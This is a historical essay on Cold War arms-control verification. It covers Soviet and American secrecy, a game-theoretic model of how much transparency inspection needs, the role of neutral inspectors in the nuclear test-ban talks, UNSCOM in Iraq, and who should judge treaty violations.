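In September Zorin accepted all but one sentence of the American draft, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. That sentence would have had inspectors check that the forces each country kept did not exceed agreed levels. McCloy and Zorin left it out of the joint statement of 20 September (London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal, *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, 1961) and set out their disagreement in separate letters. Washington did not expect a breakthrough. The State Department had told its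 negotiators that the talks would help maintain "our posture of reasonableness", and that the Soviet side was too vulnerable to propaganda for the United States to make undue concessions.

### The International Disarmament Organization

In 1962 both governments proposed three-stage disarmament plans, and both called the inspectorate the International Disarmament Organization. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) reprints the Soviet draft treaty of 15 March. Under the draft, the organisation would belong to the United Nations system and include every party to the treaty. Its international staff would adequately represent the Western, socialist and neutral groups. Inspectors would start work when disarmament began, but they could make only the checks "necessary for verification of that measure", meaning the measure a country was then carrying out.

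In theory, Moscow's proposal avoided the counting problem McCloy had raised. In the first stage, countries would destroy every missile, aircraft, warship, submarine and gun that could deliver a nuclear weapon, leaving none for inspectors to count. But a country might hold some back, and the inspectors would have no general right to look for them.

The American outline, published a month later, proposed cutting major weapons by about 30 per cent in the first stage, with inspectors checking the remaining 70 per cent as well as the cuts. To limit how much inspectors saw at once, the outline suggested that each country divide its territory into zones and declare what each zone held. Inspectors would then choose which zones to open, a few at a time. The compromise was clever because a false declaration anywhere would carry some risk of discovery. But a country could not choose which zone was opened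 first, and that zone might contain the weapons it most wanted to hide.

That September Moscow amended its draft to let the two superpowers keep a small, agreed number of intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage. In 1965 it extended this to the third. The change made the plan less alarming to governments that relied on nuclear deterrence, but it also brought back McCloy's problem, since somebody would have to verify how many missiles the two countries had kept.

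### What Soviet secrecy was hiding

Khrushchev had good reason to keep inspectors away from his missile bases. In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. After studying satellite photographs, analysts cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in a new National Intelligence Estimate on 21 September, the day after the McCloy–Zorin statement. Even the lower figure was probably too high.

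A force that small depends heavily on secrecy. An enemy with an accurate list of the launchers could hope to destroy all of them in one attack. A top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet worry about inspection. Access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so make it easier to strike Soviet weapons before the Soviets could fire them.

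Secrecy also let Khrushchev bargain as if his missile force were large. On the day he closed the missile bases to inspectors, he told McCloy that the Soviet Union was "a match for the US" and had enough nuclear weapons for a war. His threats against Western Europe were credible because shorter-range Soviet missiles could reach it, but his claim to equality with the United States was much weaker, and a count of launchers would have shown this. This may be what he meant when he said that the Americans might lose interest in disarmament once they saw what he had, though the wording in the translated record is unclear.

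Britain, like the Soviet Union, wanted to hide its military weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which Britain could tolerate only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman found that British officials also feared inspection would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth.

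Secrecy partly worked against Soviet interests, because inflated estimates of the Soviet force helped to justify the American missile programme. An inspectorate that reported the true number in 1960 might have eased American fears. But the United States went on building missiles after it learned the truth, so Khrushchev was not obviously wrong to think that candour would gain him little. He could not keep the secret, however, and American satellites had revealed most of it by the time his negotiators finished defending it.

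### The Western reply, and Washington's own secrets

Western governments answered the charge of spying by arguing that secrecy gave the Soviet Union a military advantage, which inspection would only offset. Soviet intelligence could learn a great deal without an inspectorate from the free American press and open debates about the defence budget, while American intelligence had no such sources in the Soviet Union. The CIA's analysts had made a similar calculation in 1951, when they expected the United States to gain more of the collateral information because the Soviet system was so closed.

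This point about who had the advantage is fair, but it supports the Soviet premise that inspection would shift the military balance. Governments seldom give up an advantage because a rival points out that the arrangement is unequal, and Soviet negotiators could reasonably ask what they would get in exchange.

Soviet refusal of inspection was not reliable evidence that Moscow meant to cheat, though some Western officials treated it as such. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s at presidential palaces and at the offices of Saddam Hussein's personal security agency. American officials assumed that Saddam was hiding banned weapons, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam was afraid that the inspections would help the United States to overthrow him. He had grounds for this, since the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and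 reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, so the case shows only that a government that is not hiding treaty violations may have other reasons to keep inspectors out.

Washington also guarded its secrets. The CIA recommended in 1951 that any census exclude technical details of weapons, although unrestricted inspection was the only way to get full disclosure from Moscow. Its analysts thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. When the United States proposed its freeze on missiles and bombers in 1964, officials worried that inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that help warheads get past missile defences. According to Coe and Vaynman, a senior official later admitted that checking inventories by inspection was "no more acceptable to the Americans than to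 the Russians". At one stage of the freeze talks, it was the Soviet Union that proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported a chemical weapons proposal that would have opened all government facilities to foreign inspectors. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed it because they did not think the United States should propose what it could not itself accept. In 1987 American officials backed away from their own demand to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time.

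Coe and Vaynman conclude that Washington sometimes made insincere proposals, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. American officials generally worried more about missing Soviet violations than about Soviet inspectors. But this may not mean they valued secrecy less, because for most of the Cold War they could count on Moscow to refuse.

### When the harm outweighs the treaty

Inspection reveals secrets, but a treaty may be worth some exposure. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to find out when it is. They begin by asking why rivals rarely agree to limit arms. An arms race leaves both sides poorer, so both should prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. But a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, so there must be some reason why it won't.

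In the model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. In each round the first state can spend an amount *k* on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, and *τ* rises as the first state opens itself to inspection. The first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

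Here *S* is the two sides' benefit from the agreement compared with its collapse, and it caps the reward the monitoring state can offer. *G* is what the cheat would gain from new weapons compared with being caught, and *δ* discounts later benefits. The left side is the cheat's expected loss. The cheat forfeits the reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become visible, or if it fails and the monitoring state notices. The right side is the cheat's expected gain, minus the cost of the attempt.

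The inequality gives a minimum for *τ*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement gives a maximum. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will not allow that much access. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of access will satisfy both states. If spies and satellites already provide the minimum transparency, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors.

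One surprising result is that an agreement would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether a state had complied, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the possibility of cheating combined with the need to expose other secrets to detect it. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account because battleships took years to build in plain view and could be counted without inspectors. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, which would have required inspecting factories that could switch between civil and military production.

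The theory fits the Soviet record well, but Soviet leaders also had other motives. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was a good reason to refuse it regardless of what inspectors might see. The 1963 American paper also described a "fundamental objection" by Soviet leaders to any authority on their territory that they did not control. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that verification matters only once two rivals want an agreement. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, which introduces a 2026 book by one of the theory's two authors, describes how political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Although the fear of revealing too much to inspectors can stop two governments that want an agreement, a failed negotiation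 does not prove that they wanted one.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model. A host country has agreed to limit its missiles, and its rival wants to send inspectors. The host would gain 30 points from a secret build-up that went undetected and lose 20 from one that was detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. This is zero at *p* = 0.6, so inspection must catch at least 60 per cent of violations to remove the incentive to cheat. The rival gains 10 points from keeping the agreement, and would break it if it could gain more by using what its inspectors learned.

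| Access for inspectors | Chance of detecting a build-up | Rival's gain from secrets if missile bases stand alone | Rival's gain if they share sites with other forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destruction sites only | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Declared bases as well | 70% | 7 | 18 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 95% | 15 | 40 |

If the missile bases stand alone, access to declared bases works because cheating would leave the host 5 points worse off on average and the rival could gain only 7 points by exploiting what it saw. Access only to destruction sites would not deter cheating, which would then gain the host an average of 20 points. Access to all sites would reveal too much.

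If the missiles share their sites with other forces, no level of access works. Inspectors who see only the destruction sites do little harm but fail to deter cheating. Either of the wider forms of access would deter it, but would give the rival more than 10 points' worth of secrets. The talks can therefore fail even if both countries are honest and reasonable. Satellites could still make the agreement workable if they raised the chance of detection at the lowest level of access from 20 to 65 per cent.

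Coe and Vaynman accept in principle that neutral inspectors could also save the agreement if they visited the declared bases and didn't pass on the secrets worth 18 points. But if the host expects them to report only four out of five violations they find, its expected chance of being caught falls from 70 to 56 per cent, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

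## Neutrality: why neither side trusted the UN or neutral states

A neutral third party could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy by reporting only whether the host was keeping the treaty. Its inspectors would have to avoid leaking what they learned and avoid favouring one side when they chose where to look or what to report, and both rivals would have to believe them.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over these conditions most thoroughly in the nuclear test ban talks. They and Britain met 353 times in Geneva between October 1958 and January 1962 and designed much of an international body that would have worked on their own territory. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs the talks from the official records and from interviews with American, British and UN participants.

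### The control posts

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, each with about 30 specialists to run seismographs and other instruments. About ten ships would cover the oceans, and aircraft would sample the air for radioactive debris. Because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, inspection teams would visit the sites of some unexplained events.

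The Western governments wanted an international staff at each post, with host-country nationals limited to administrative and support jobs. Each post would need 61 people and the whole network about 10,000, at a time when the UN Secretariat employed little more than 4,000. Inspection teams would set out whenever an event met agreed technical criteria. The new body would have the power to investigate inside a superpower against its wishes, which no existing international body had.

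Under the Soviet plan, the host country's own citizens would run each post. One or two "controllers" from the other side would seal the instruments, countersign the reports and record any disagreement. Inspection teams would be staffed similarly, and any of the three nuclear powers could veto a visit. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, said openly that each side would be controlling the other. This arrangement had the advantage of not relying on anyone's neutrality. Jacobson and Stein remark that the plan came close to legalising some kinds of national intelligence work.

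Western delegates argued that a Soviet technician who recorded a suspicious signal could not be relied on to put the control organisation before his government. Tsarapkin had the same doubt about an international staff. He said Westerners dominated the secretariats of the main international organisations, so Moscow had no assurance that its own people would get important jobs. Both arguments depend on the assumption that people keep their national loyalties when they take an international post. President Truman had already acted on that assumption in January 1953, when he ordered loyalty investigations of Americans working for the UN.

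The two sides moved much closer on staffing. In July 1959 the West proposed that Soviet citizens fill a third of the posts' technical jobs, British and American citizens another third, and people from other countries the rest. Moscow accepted this in December, provided the last third was split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries. People from uncommitted countries would then have held one job in nine, or three or four at a typical post. The West preferred to let the head of the organisation choose who filled the last third, since some countries did not clearly belong to any of the three groups. Tsarapkin replied that the head could then give all of those jobs to Westerners, who would have two-thirds of the staff. In June 1960 Britain offered to keep an equal balance between the two sides' interests, but the negotiators never agreed on the wording.

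Inspection teams had even less room for neutrals. In May 1960 the Western governments suggested that Westerners staff the teams visiting Soviet sites and that Soviet citizens staff those visiting Western ones. Their draft treaty of April 1961 kept this rule, so the organisation would have been international mainly in name in its most sensitive work. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) explains that such arrangements are attractive because a government can judge information more easily when its own trusted people have collected it, and has less reason to fear incompetence or sabotage. Finkelstein thought impartial inspectors made more sense where many countries were involved, or where inspection went so deep that the host would not tolerate its rival's officials. For example, Congress would be unlikely to let communist inspectors question employees of the Atomic Energy Commission in detail.

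### Counting the neutral votes

A control commission would supervise the network. The three nuclear powers would have permanent seats, and the negotiators soon agreed that there should be four other members but not which countries they should be. The table shows how many neutral votes each bloc would have needed for a simple majority, assuming its members voted together.

| Proposal | Western seats | Soviet-bloc seats | Neutral seats | Neutral votes the West would need | Neutral votes the Soviet bloc would need |
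| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, 1959–60 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Soviet, 1959–60 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Western, 1961 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Moscow's objection to the earlier Western formula was reasonable, because Britain and the United States both had permanent seats, which put the West one vote ahead from the start. The Western governments objected that the Soviet formula would leave a single neutral country to decide every dispute. It would also have given the Soviet bloc enough votes to defeat the budget, which needed a two-thirds majority. In April 1961 Tsarapkin accepted the formula that gave the two blocs equal numbers of seats.

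The Soviet government also wanted a veto. On 30 January 1959 it listed seven kinds of decision that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including the dispatch of inspection teams and any finding of a violation. A few weeks earlier the American delegation had presented new seismic data suggesting that earthquakes comparable in size to a given explosion were about twice as common as the experts had thought, which meant more unexplained events to inspect. Tsarapkin accused the Americans of using the data to justify ten times as many inspection groups, and Jacobson and Stein think the prospect of more inspections gave Moscow another reason to insist on a veto.

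By November 1959, the Soviet government had dropped or offered to drop most of the list. It would give up its veto over inspections if the West accepted a fixed number of them each year. If each side had a right to a few visits, neither would need a neutral official to decide which events were suspicious enough to inspect, and the host would know the most it would have to expose.

Moscow even accepted a single chief executive, the Administrator, who would probably come from an uncommitted country and whose appointment would need the agreement of all three nuclear powers. In July 1960 the negotiators agreed on five deputies, two from each side and one from an uncommitted country, but not on how to appoint them. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by then the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet government evidently distrusted neutral officials, but it was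 willing to work with one it had helped choose and whose powers it had helped limit.

### "No neutral men"

That willingness disappeared on 21 March 1961. The talks were resuming after President Kennedy took office, and his delegate, Arthur Dean, had brought concessions. Before Dean could speak, Tsarapkin demanded replacing the Administrator with a council of three, one member each for the Western countries, the Soviet bloc and the neutral states. People called the scheme the troika, after the Russian three-horse carriage. Tsarapkin would say only that the members would "act in agreement", which in practice gave each of them a veto over everything the organisation did, including inspections.

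On 10 April Khrushchev defended the idea to the American columnist Walter Lippmann, saying that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. He had Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, in mind. In September 1960, during a power struggle in the newly independent Congo, UN officials had closed the airports and the main radio station. The closures did the most harm to Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister, whom Moscow supported, and the UN representative who ordered them was an American. That month Khrushchev demanded a three-man leadership for the UN. According to Time's *Russia*, he later admitted that the idea had begun with the Congo and called it a basic, non-negotiable Soviet position.

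The complaint had some substance, since an official can follow UN instructions and still decide who wins a civil war. But three officials with vetoes would not necessarily be fairer, because a council that needs unanimity protects whichever side benefits from inaction. In a dispute over inspection, that is the side with something to hide. In an April memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, McCloy similarly thought the council would in effect nullify independent inspection, and that accepting it would open the way to a serious attack on the UN. Few neutral governments liked the council either, because they had seen how Soviet vetoes could paralyse the bodies they relied on.

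In *No Neutral Men*, the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, gave Khrushchev a more hopeful reply. It trusted scientists to be impartial and urged Kennedy to name reputable ones willing to carry out inspections. It had only American scientists in mind, which would have done little to reassure Moscow.

Tsarapkin may have made the demand to stall the talks. The Soviet Union began a huge series of nuclear tests on 1 September, and experts thought the preparations must have taken at least six months and probably a year or more. The State Department's *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24* lists the American delegation's other guesses, including that Moscow wanted three-way control of general disarmament and feared that a single Administrator for the test ban would set a precedent. Khrushchev's anger over the Congo was probably real, as he was making the same demand about other international bodies.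 Even so, the bargaining of 1959 and 1960 is better evidence of what the Soviet government could accept when it wanted a treaty.

On 30 August 1961 the Americans made one more offer. Under it, seven of the eleven commission members could have dismissed the Administrator, and people from uncommitted countries could have made up half of each inspection team on a nuclear power's territory. The negotiators never discussed it, because Moscow announced that evening that it would resume testing.

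### American doubts about neutrals

The United States argued for impartial inspection throughout these talks, but it had recently helped end the work of a neutral commission. The Korean armistice of July 1953 allowed both sides to bring in weapons only to replace worn-out ones. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check this at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea. The US-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

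The commission had two members from each list, so it could not reach a majority when the pairs disagreed, which they often did. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks were obstructing inspections in the North, and American commanders accused them of spying in the South. In 1956 the UN Command made the inspection teams leave the South. In 1957 it announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in early 1958.

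The commission was a poor test of neutrality, since two of its members were Soviet allies. The United States also wanted newer weapons in the South and had its own reasons to want the inspectors gone. But the case shows that when enemies have to agree on a list of neutrals, each may pick countries it expects to be friendly, which can produce a balanced committee that cannot decide anything. American officials had already seen this happen when Tsarapkin proposed his council.

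The Western powers were also losing confidence in the UN. The majorities that had supported them in 1946 became less dependable as former colonies joined, with 17 new members in 1960 alone. In the autumn of 1961 the General Assembly endorsed the Western position on a test ban for the first time. It also called, by 71 votes to 20, for both sides to stop testing while they negotiated, though the Western powers and the Soviet bloc both voted against the resolution. Over American and British opposition, it declared that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, which amounted to an attack on Western defence policy.

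This mattered because the American case for impartial inspection was partly about public opinion. If Moscow cheated, Washington could do little except resume its own tests. Jacobson and Stein describe Western officials' persistent fear that they would know about a violation but be unable to prove it. The officials believed that voters and neutral governments would not accept secret American intelligence as grounds for leaving a treaty, but might accept the word of an international body.

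Events in September 1961 gave reason to doubt this. Moscow had broken a moratorium of nearly three years and announced it on the radio, so nobody needed an inspector to establish the facts. Non-aligned leaders meeting in Belgrade deplored the Soviet decision but criticised the United States almost as much, which angered Kennedy. An impartial finding of a violation might well have had the same reception.

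### The eight-nation memorandum

In March 1962 the talks moved to a new disarmament committee that included eight countries outside both alliances: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. On 16 April the eight proposed a compromise. Existing national observation posts would do most of the monitoring. A commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the posts' data and report on suspicious events. Each party to the treaty would then decide for itself how to respond to the report.

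This was a modest version of the neutral go-between. It did away with the large international staff and gave the scientists no power to punish anyone. The difficulty was what would happen if the data were inconclusive. The eight wrote that every party would be obliged to give the commission the facts it needed, and that under this obligation a party "could invite" the scientists to the site.

The Soviet government took this to mean that a visit would happen only if the host chose to invite one. The American and British governments argued that the host had to allow a visit if there was no other way to establish the facts. The text supports either reading, and clearer wording would probably not have won the support of all eight.

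The Soviet reading had more merit than Western delegates suggested. A host that refused to invite the scientists would look guilty, and the other side could use the refusal as a reason to leave the treaty. But an innocent government might also refuse if the event had happened near a missile base, and its rival could not tell that refusal from a guilty one.

In August the United States and Britain offered a draft that accepted national monitoring as the basis of the system. But as Finkelstein notes, they insisted on a guaranteed right of access and on a control body made up of governments instead of the independent scientific commission. They were unwilling to leave verification to neutral scientists, and the Soviet Union would not let those scientists in without an invitation.

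### Three inspections or seven

By the end of 1962 the argument had narrowed to the number of visits. Khrushchev offered three a year on Soviet territory and believed an American negotiator had told him that would be enough. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, Moscow had made the same offer between 1959 and 1961, and the Americans had responded by asking for 10 to 12. They later came down to seven.

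Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either figure. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about other things, such as how the inspectors would work, so compromising on five might not have produced a treaty. A neutral body could have done little to help at this stage. It might have investigated a suspicious tremor more fairly than a rival would, but it had no special knowledge of how much risk Washington or Moscow should accept.

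The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the ones that required inspection. It allows them unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, which other states might detect for themselves. The treaty set up no posts, teams, commission or Administrator.

A similar bargain had been technically possible much earlier. In November 1958 Senator Albert Gore, back from a week at the talks, urged President Eisenhower to stop atmospheric tests unilaterally and seek a treaty banning only those tests. He argued that national instruments were already good enough to verify it. The administration thought that Moscow would not be interested and that the public would misunderstand a partial ban. Many State Department officials also wanted the world to see an international control system in operation, and the CIA hoped that a test ban would "open up"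 the Soviet Union. Tsarapkin did not have access to these discussions, but he was at least partly right to suspect that the West wanted the inspectors for more than detecting tests.

### Iraq and the problem of leaks

The control organisation was never set up, so the test-ban talks provide no evidence of whether its inspectors would have kept secrets. As a precaution, the negotiators agreed that a host government could comment on any inspector before he arrived and demand a replacement if he abused his position. Replacing him would not, however, recover any secrets he had already passed to his own government.

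Inspections in Iraq later tested whether UN inspectors could be neutral. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence and borrowed most of its inspectors from them, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane on its behalf. From the mid-1990s, some inspectors carried equipment to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units they suspected of hiding weapons.

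Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help someone who wanted to find him. In January 1999 American officials admitted to reporters that US intelligence officers had worked under cover in the inspection teams. Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as a senior inspector, alleged that Washington had taken over the eavesdropping operation for its own purposes. In March, press reports alleged that American agencies had hidden antennas in the relay stations for the UN's monitoring cameras and picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other governments had pressed for information outside the commission's mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

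Iraq is an extreme case, because it had lost a war and accepted inspection under threat. Under a treaty between equals, each side could retaliate if the inspectors leaked. But the cause of the leak would remain, because few countries have the specialists and intelligence needed to find hidden weapons, and those countries tend to have a strong interest in the result. An inspectorate that refused their help would keep secrets better but would find fewer hidden weapons.

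The Security Council tried to correct this in December 1999, when it replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than their own governments. These inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported finding no active weapons programmes, and the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear one. The United States and Britain invaded anyway in March 2003, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles. The more independent inspectors had been largely right, but the two governments did not believe them, or had decided on war for other reasons.

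### Mixed staffs and sealed instruments

Defenders of international inspection reply that the staff can be mixed, as the test-ban negotiators planned. If Soviet, Western and neutral technicians read the same seismograph, none of them can easily falsify the record or suppress a signal. This can work even if neither side believes that anyone is neutral, as long as both believe the technicians are watching one another.

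Mixed staffing counters bias well but makes leaks more likely, because more governments have someone present. It is much better suited to a seismic post, where there is little to see besides the instruments, than to a missile factory. Someone must also choose the neutral members. In 1968 Wainhouse and colleagues still listed recruiting competent, impartial staff among the problems an arms control organisation would have to solve.

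The other reply is to replace people with automatic instruments. A sealed seismograph has no nationality and records only tremors, so it can reveal few secrets. In 1959 an American panel suggested large numbers of unmanned stations. This embarrassed the American delegate in Geneva, who was then arguing that only an international staff could prevent tampering, and Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction. The US Atomic Energy Commission once refused to trust any instrument operated by Soviet technicians.

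Attitudes changed quickly once both sides took the idea of sealed, automatic monitoring stations seriously. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists discussed these stations, which they called "black boxes", and that December the Soviet government proposed sites for some on its own territory. The American government had become willing to accept stations run by the host country under international supervision. The international monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban relies heavily on similar automatic stations.

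In 1963 seismic recording boxes could not eliminate the need for visits, because even a recording that no one had tampered with might not show whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The boxes could reduce the number of doubtful events, and so the number of foreign inspections, but the two governments still had to agree on how many visits to allow for the events that remained.

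## Who decides that a treaty has been broken

During the test ban talks, American politicians were more willing to share seismic evidence than to let others decide what it meant. SIPRI reports that influential members of Congress objected to a proposal to let an international commission judge whether the evidence was good enough to justify an inspection. One senator said that no other nationality could "overrule any decision made by our scientists" about where a tremor had started. If the Russians then refused to let inspectors in, he thought the United States should end the arrangement.

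A government gives up little by letting others examine the same data, because its analysts can still draw their own conclusions. But a binding verdict would affect whether the government could leave the treaty, build new weapons or say nothing.

### Reasons to keep the verdict

If an inspectorate wrongly cleared a country that was secretly building missiles, the inspectors would be embarrassed, but the country's rival might lose a war. The rival could probably still leave the treaty legally, but the inspectorate's finding would make leaving harder, because allies and legislators could cite it as a reason not to pay for new weapons.

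A single wrong acquittal was unlikely to be fatal while each side had thousands of warheads. SIPRI examined an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long and carrying several warheads, in ordinary-looking sheds. Many people would have had to keep the secret, and the United States might still have retaliated with its surviving weapons. SIPRI concluded that the more a violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to hide. A wrong acquittal would have been much more dangerous under the general disarmament that the two governments discussed in 1961, because a few hidden bombs could then have been decisive.

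A mistaken finding that a country had violated a treaty would endanger that country. According to SIPRI, a deliberate and militarily important violation could justify ending the treaty or, if it were threatening enough, a pre-emptive attack. An official finding of guilt would make either response look like enforcement of the law. A government that wanted to escape a treaty could also demand inspections it expected its rival to refuse, then blame the rival for the treaty's collapse.

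During the talks that led to SALT I, the 1972 agreements on strategic weapons, the Americans suggested inspections on request and accepted that a refusal would not count as a violation. Soviet negotiators still worried about the political consequences of refusing. They had grounds to worry, because American planners for the test ban had earlier assumed that refusing an inspection would itself be a violation. Moscow also had reason to fear an outside verdict, since Western governments could often outvote it in international agencies.

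Proving a case can also reveal how a government got its evidence. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry, the data its missiles radioed back during test flights. SALT II would have banned encryption that impeded verification but allowed it otherwise. When the United States complained in confidential talks, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data it needed and which it thought they were hiding. The Americans were reluctant to answer, because the reply would have shown how well their satellites could intercept and interpret the signals. A neutral tribunal would have had to ask much the same questions. Even if it had heard the answers in secret, the United States would have had to trust every member not to leak them.

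A government may also want to choose how to respond to a breach that everybody can see. The Rush–Bagot agreement has allowed the United States and Canada only a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes since 1818. SIPRI found that both countries had violated it repeatedly, sometimes in ways that mattered militarily at the time, and that it had survived for more than 165 years. Neither wanted to end the agreement over a violation, and an inspectorate required to announce every breach might have done more harm than the violations themselves.

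At other times a government wants publicity. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations in the same week that the president gave a conciliatory speech calling for new negotiations. SIPRI thought that the two messages undermined each other, but a government that judges violations itself can at least try to combine them. International bodies can be discreet too. The IAEA keeps minor discrepancies confidential because it needs the co-operation of the states it inspects. But the agency decides when to make its findings public, and it will not time them to suit a superpower's other dealings with its rival.

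### Iklé's question

The most influential argument about what should follow a violation came from Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if the likely consequences outweighed the gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Roberts (2001) examines the essay's reasoning in detail in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

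Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". He thought political and economic sanctions might restrain a cautious government but would do less against an adventurous one, and were unlikely to work without military measures. The injured country might also hesitate to impose them if a quarrel would upset its other plans.

He divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures would return the injured country to the position it would have held without the treaty, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. A country that expects only this response has little to lose by cheating. If the other side detects the violation, the two are roughly where they started. Otherwise, the violator gains an advantage. It therefore still gains on average, unless detection is certain and the response is quick. Punitive measures would involve a military build-up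 large enough to leave the violator worse off than before it cheated. They would deter cheating more effectively, but the injured country would have to pay for the weapons and accept the risks of a renewed arms race.

An inspectorate could publish a finding and perhaps ask its members to impose sanctions, but the injured country and its allies would have to build any weapons needed in response. A government that expected to bear those costs would understandably want to decide whether a violation justified them.

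Iklé saw some use for outsiders. He wanted evidence that would strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", since voters would have to support the response. He also thought that international organisations could help sustain the will to punish a violator, though the violator might exploit their weaknesses. His argument supports having international bodies provide evidence more than having them decide whether a treaty has been broken.

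National judgement is also open to doubt because a government that must respond to a violation has an incentive not to find one. In *The Verification Issue* (1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey complained that Moscow had faced almost no political or military penalty for breaking its agreements. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), complains more broadly that he thinks Washington is slow to accuse other governments because it wants to protect the arms control process. If he is right, a neutral inspectorate might sometimes have been tougher on the Soviet Union than American officials were.

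### A commission that could only talk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 created the superpowers' main forum for compliance disputes. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it remained exposed to retaliation. Each side would monitor the other with its own technical means. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would "consider" compliance questions and ambiguous situations.

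The commission's members were diplomats, soldiers, technical experts and intelligence officers from the two countries, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year. They could exchange information voluntarily, agree on how to dismantle banned equipment and discuss amendments. The treaty provided for no neutral member and gave the commission no power to rule that either country had broken it. Under Article XV, each country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at risk. The 1963 test ban also left that decision to each party.

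This worked fairly well for misunderstandings. According to a history of the treaty in Russian Life (2008), Moscow had responded to every American complaint up to that point by either stopping the activity or providing information that eased American concern. SIPRI attributes much of the commission's success in the 1970s to confidentiality and to the members' assumption that both governments wanted to keep the treaty. The members could take up a problem before either side had accused the other in public, and write detailed rules to stop it recurring.

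The same features made the commission unsuited to handling a deliberate violation. If one side denied the charge, the members could only keep discussing it. Dewey objected that even Congress could not see the commission's records, and Roberts quotes an American defence secretary who called the commission "a diplomatic carpet" for Soviet violations. These criticisms are fair if the commission was meant to be a court, but neither government had wanted a court.

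### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

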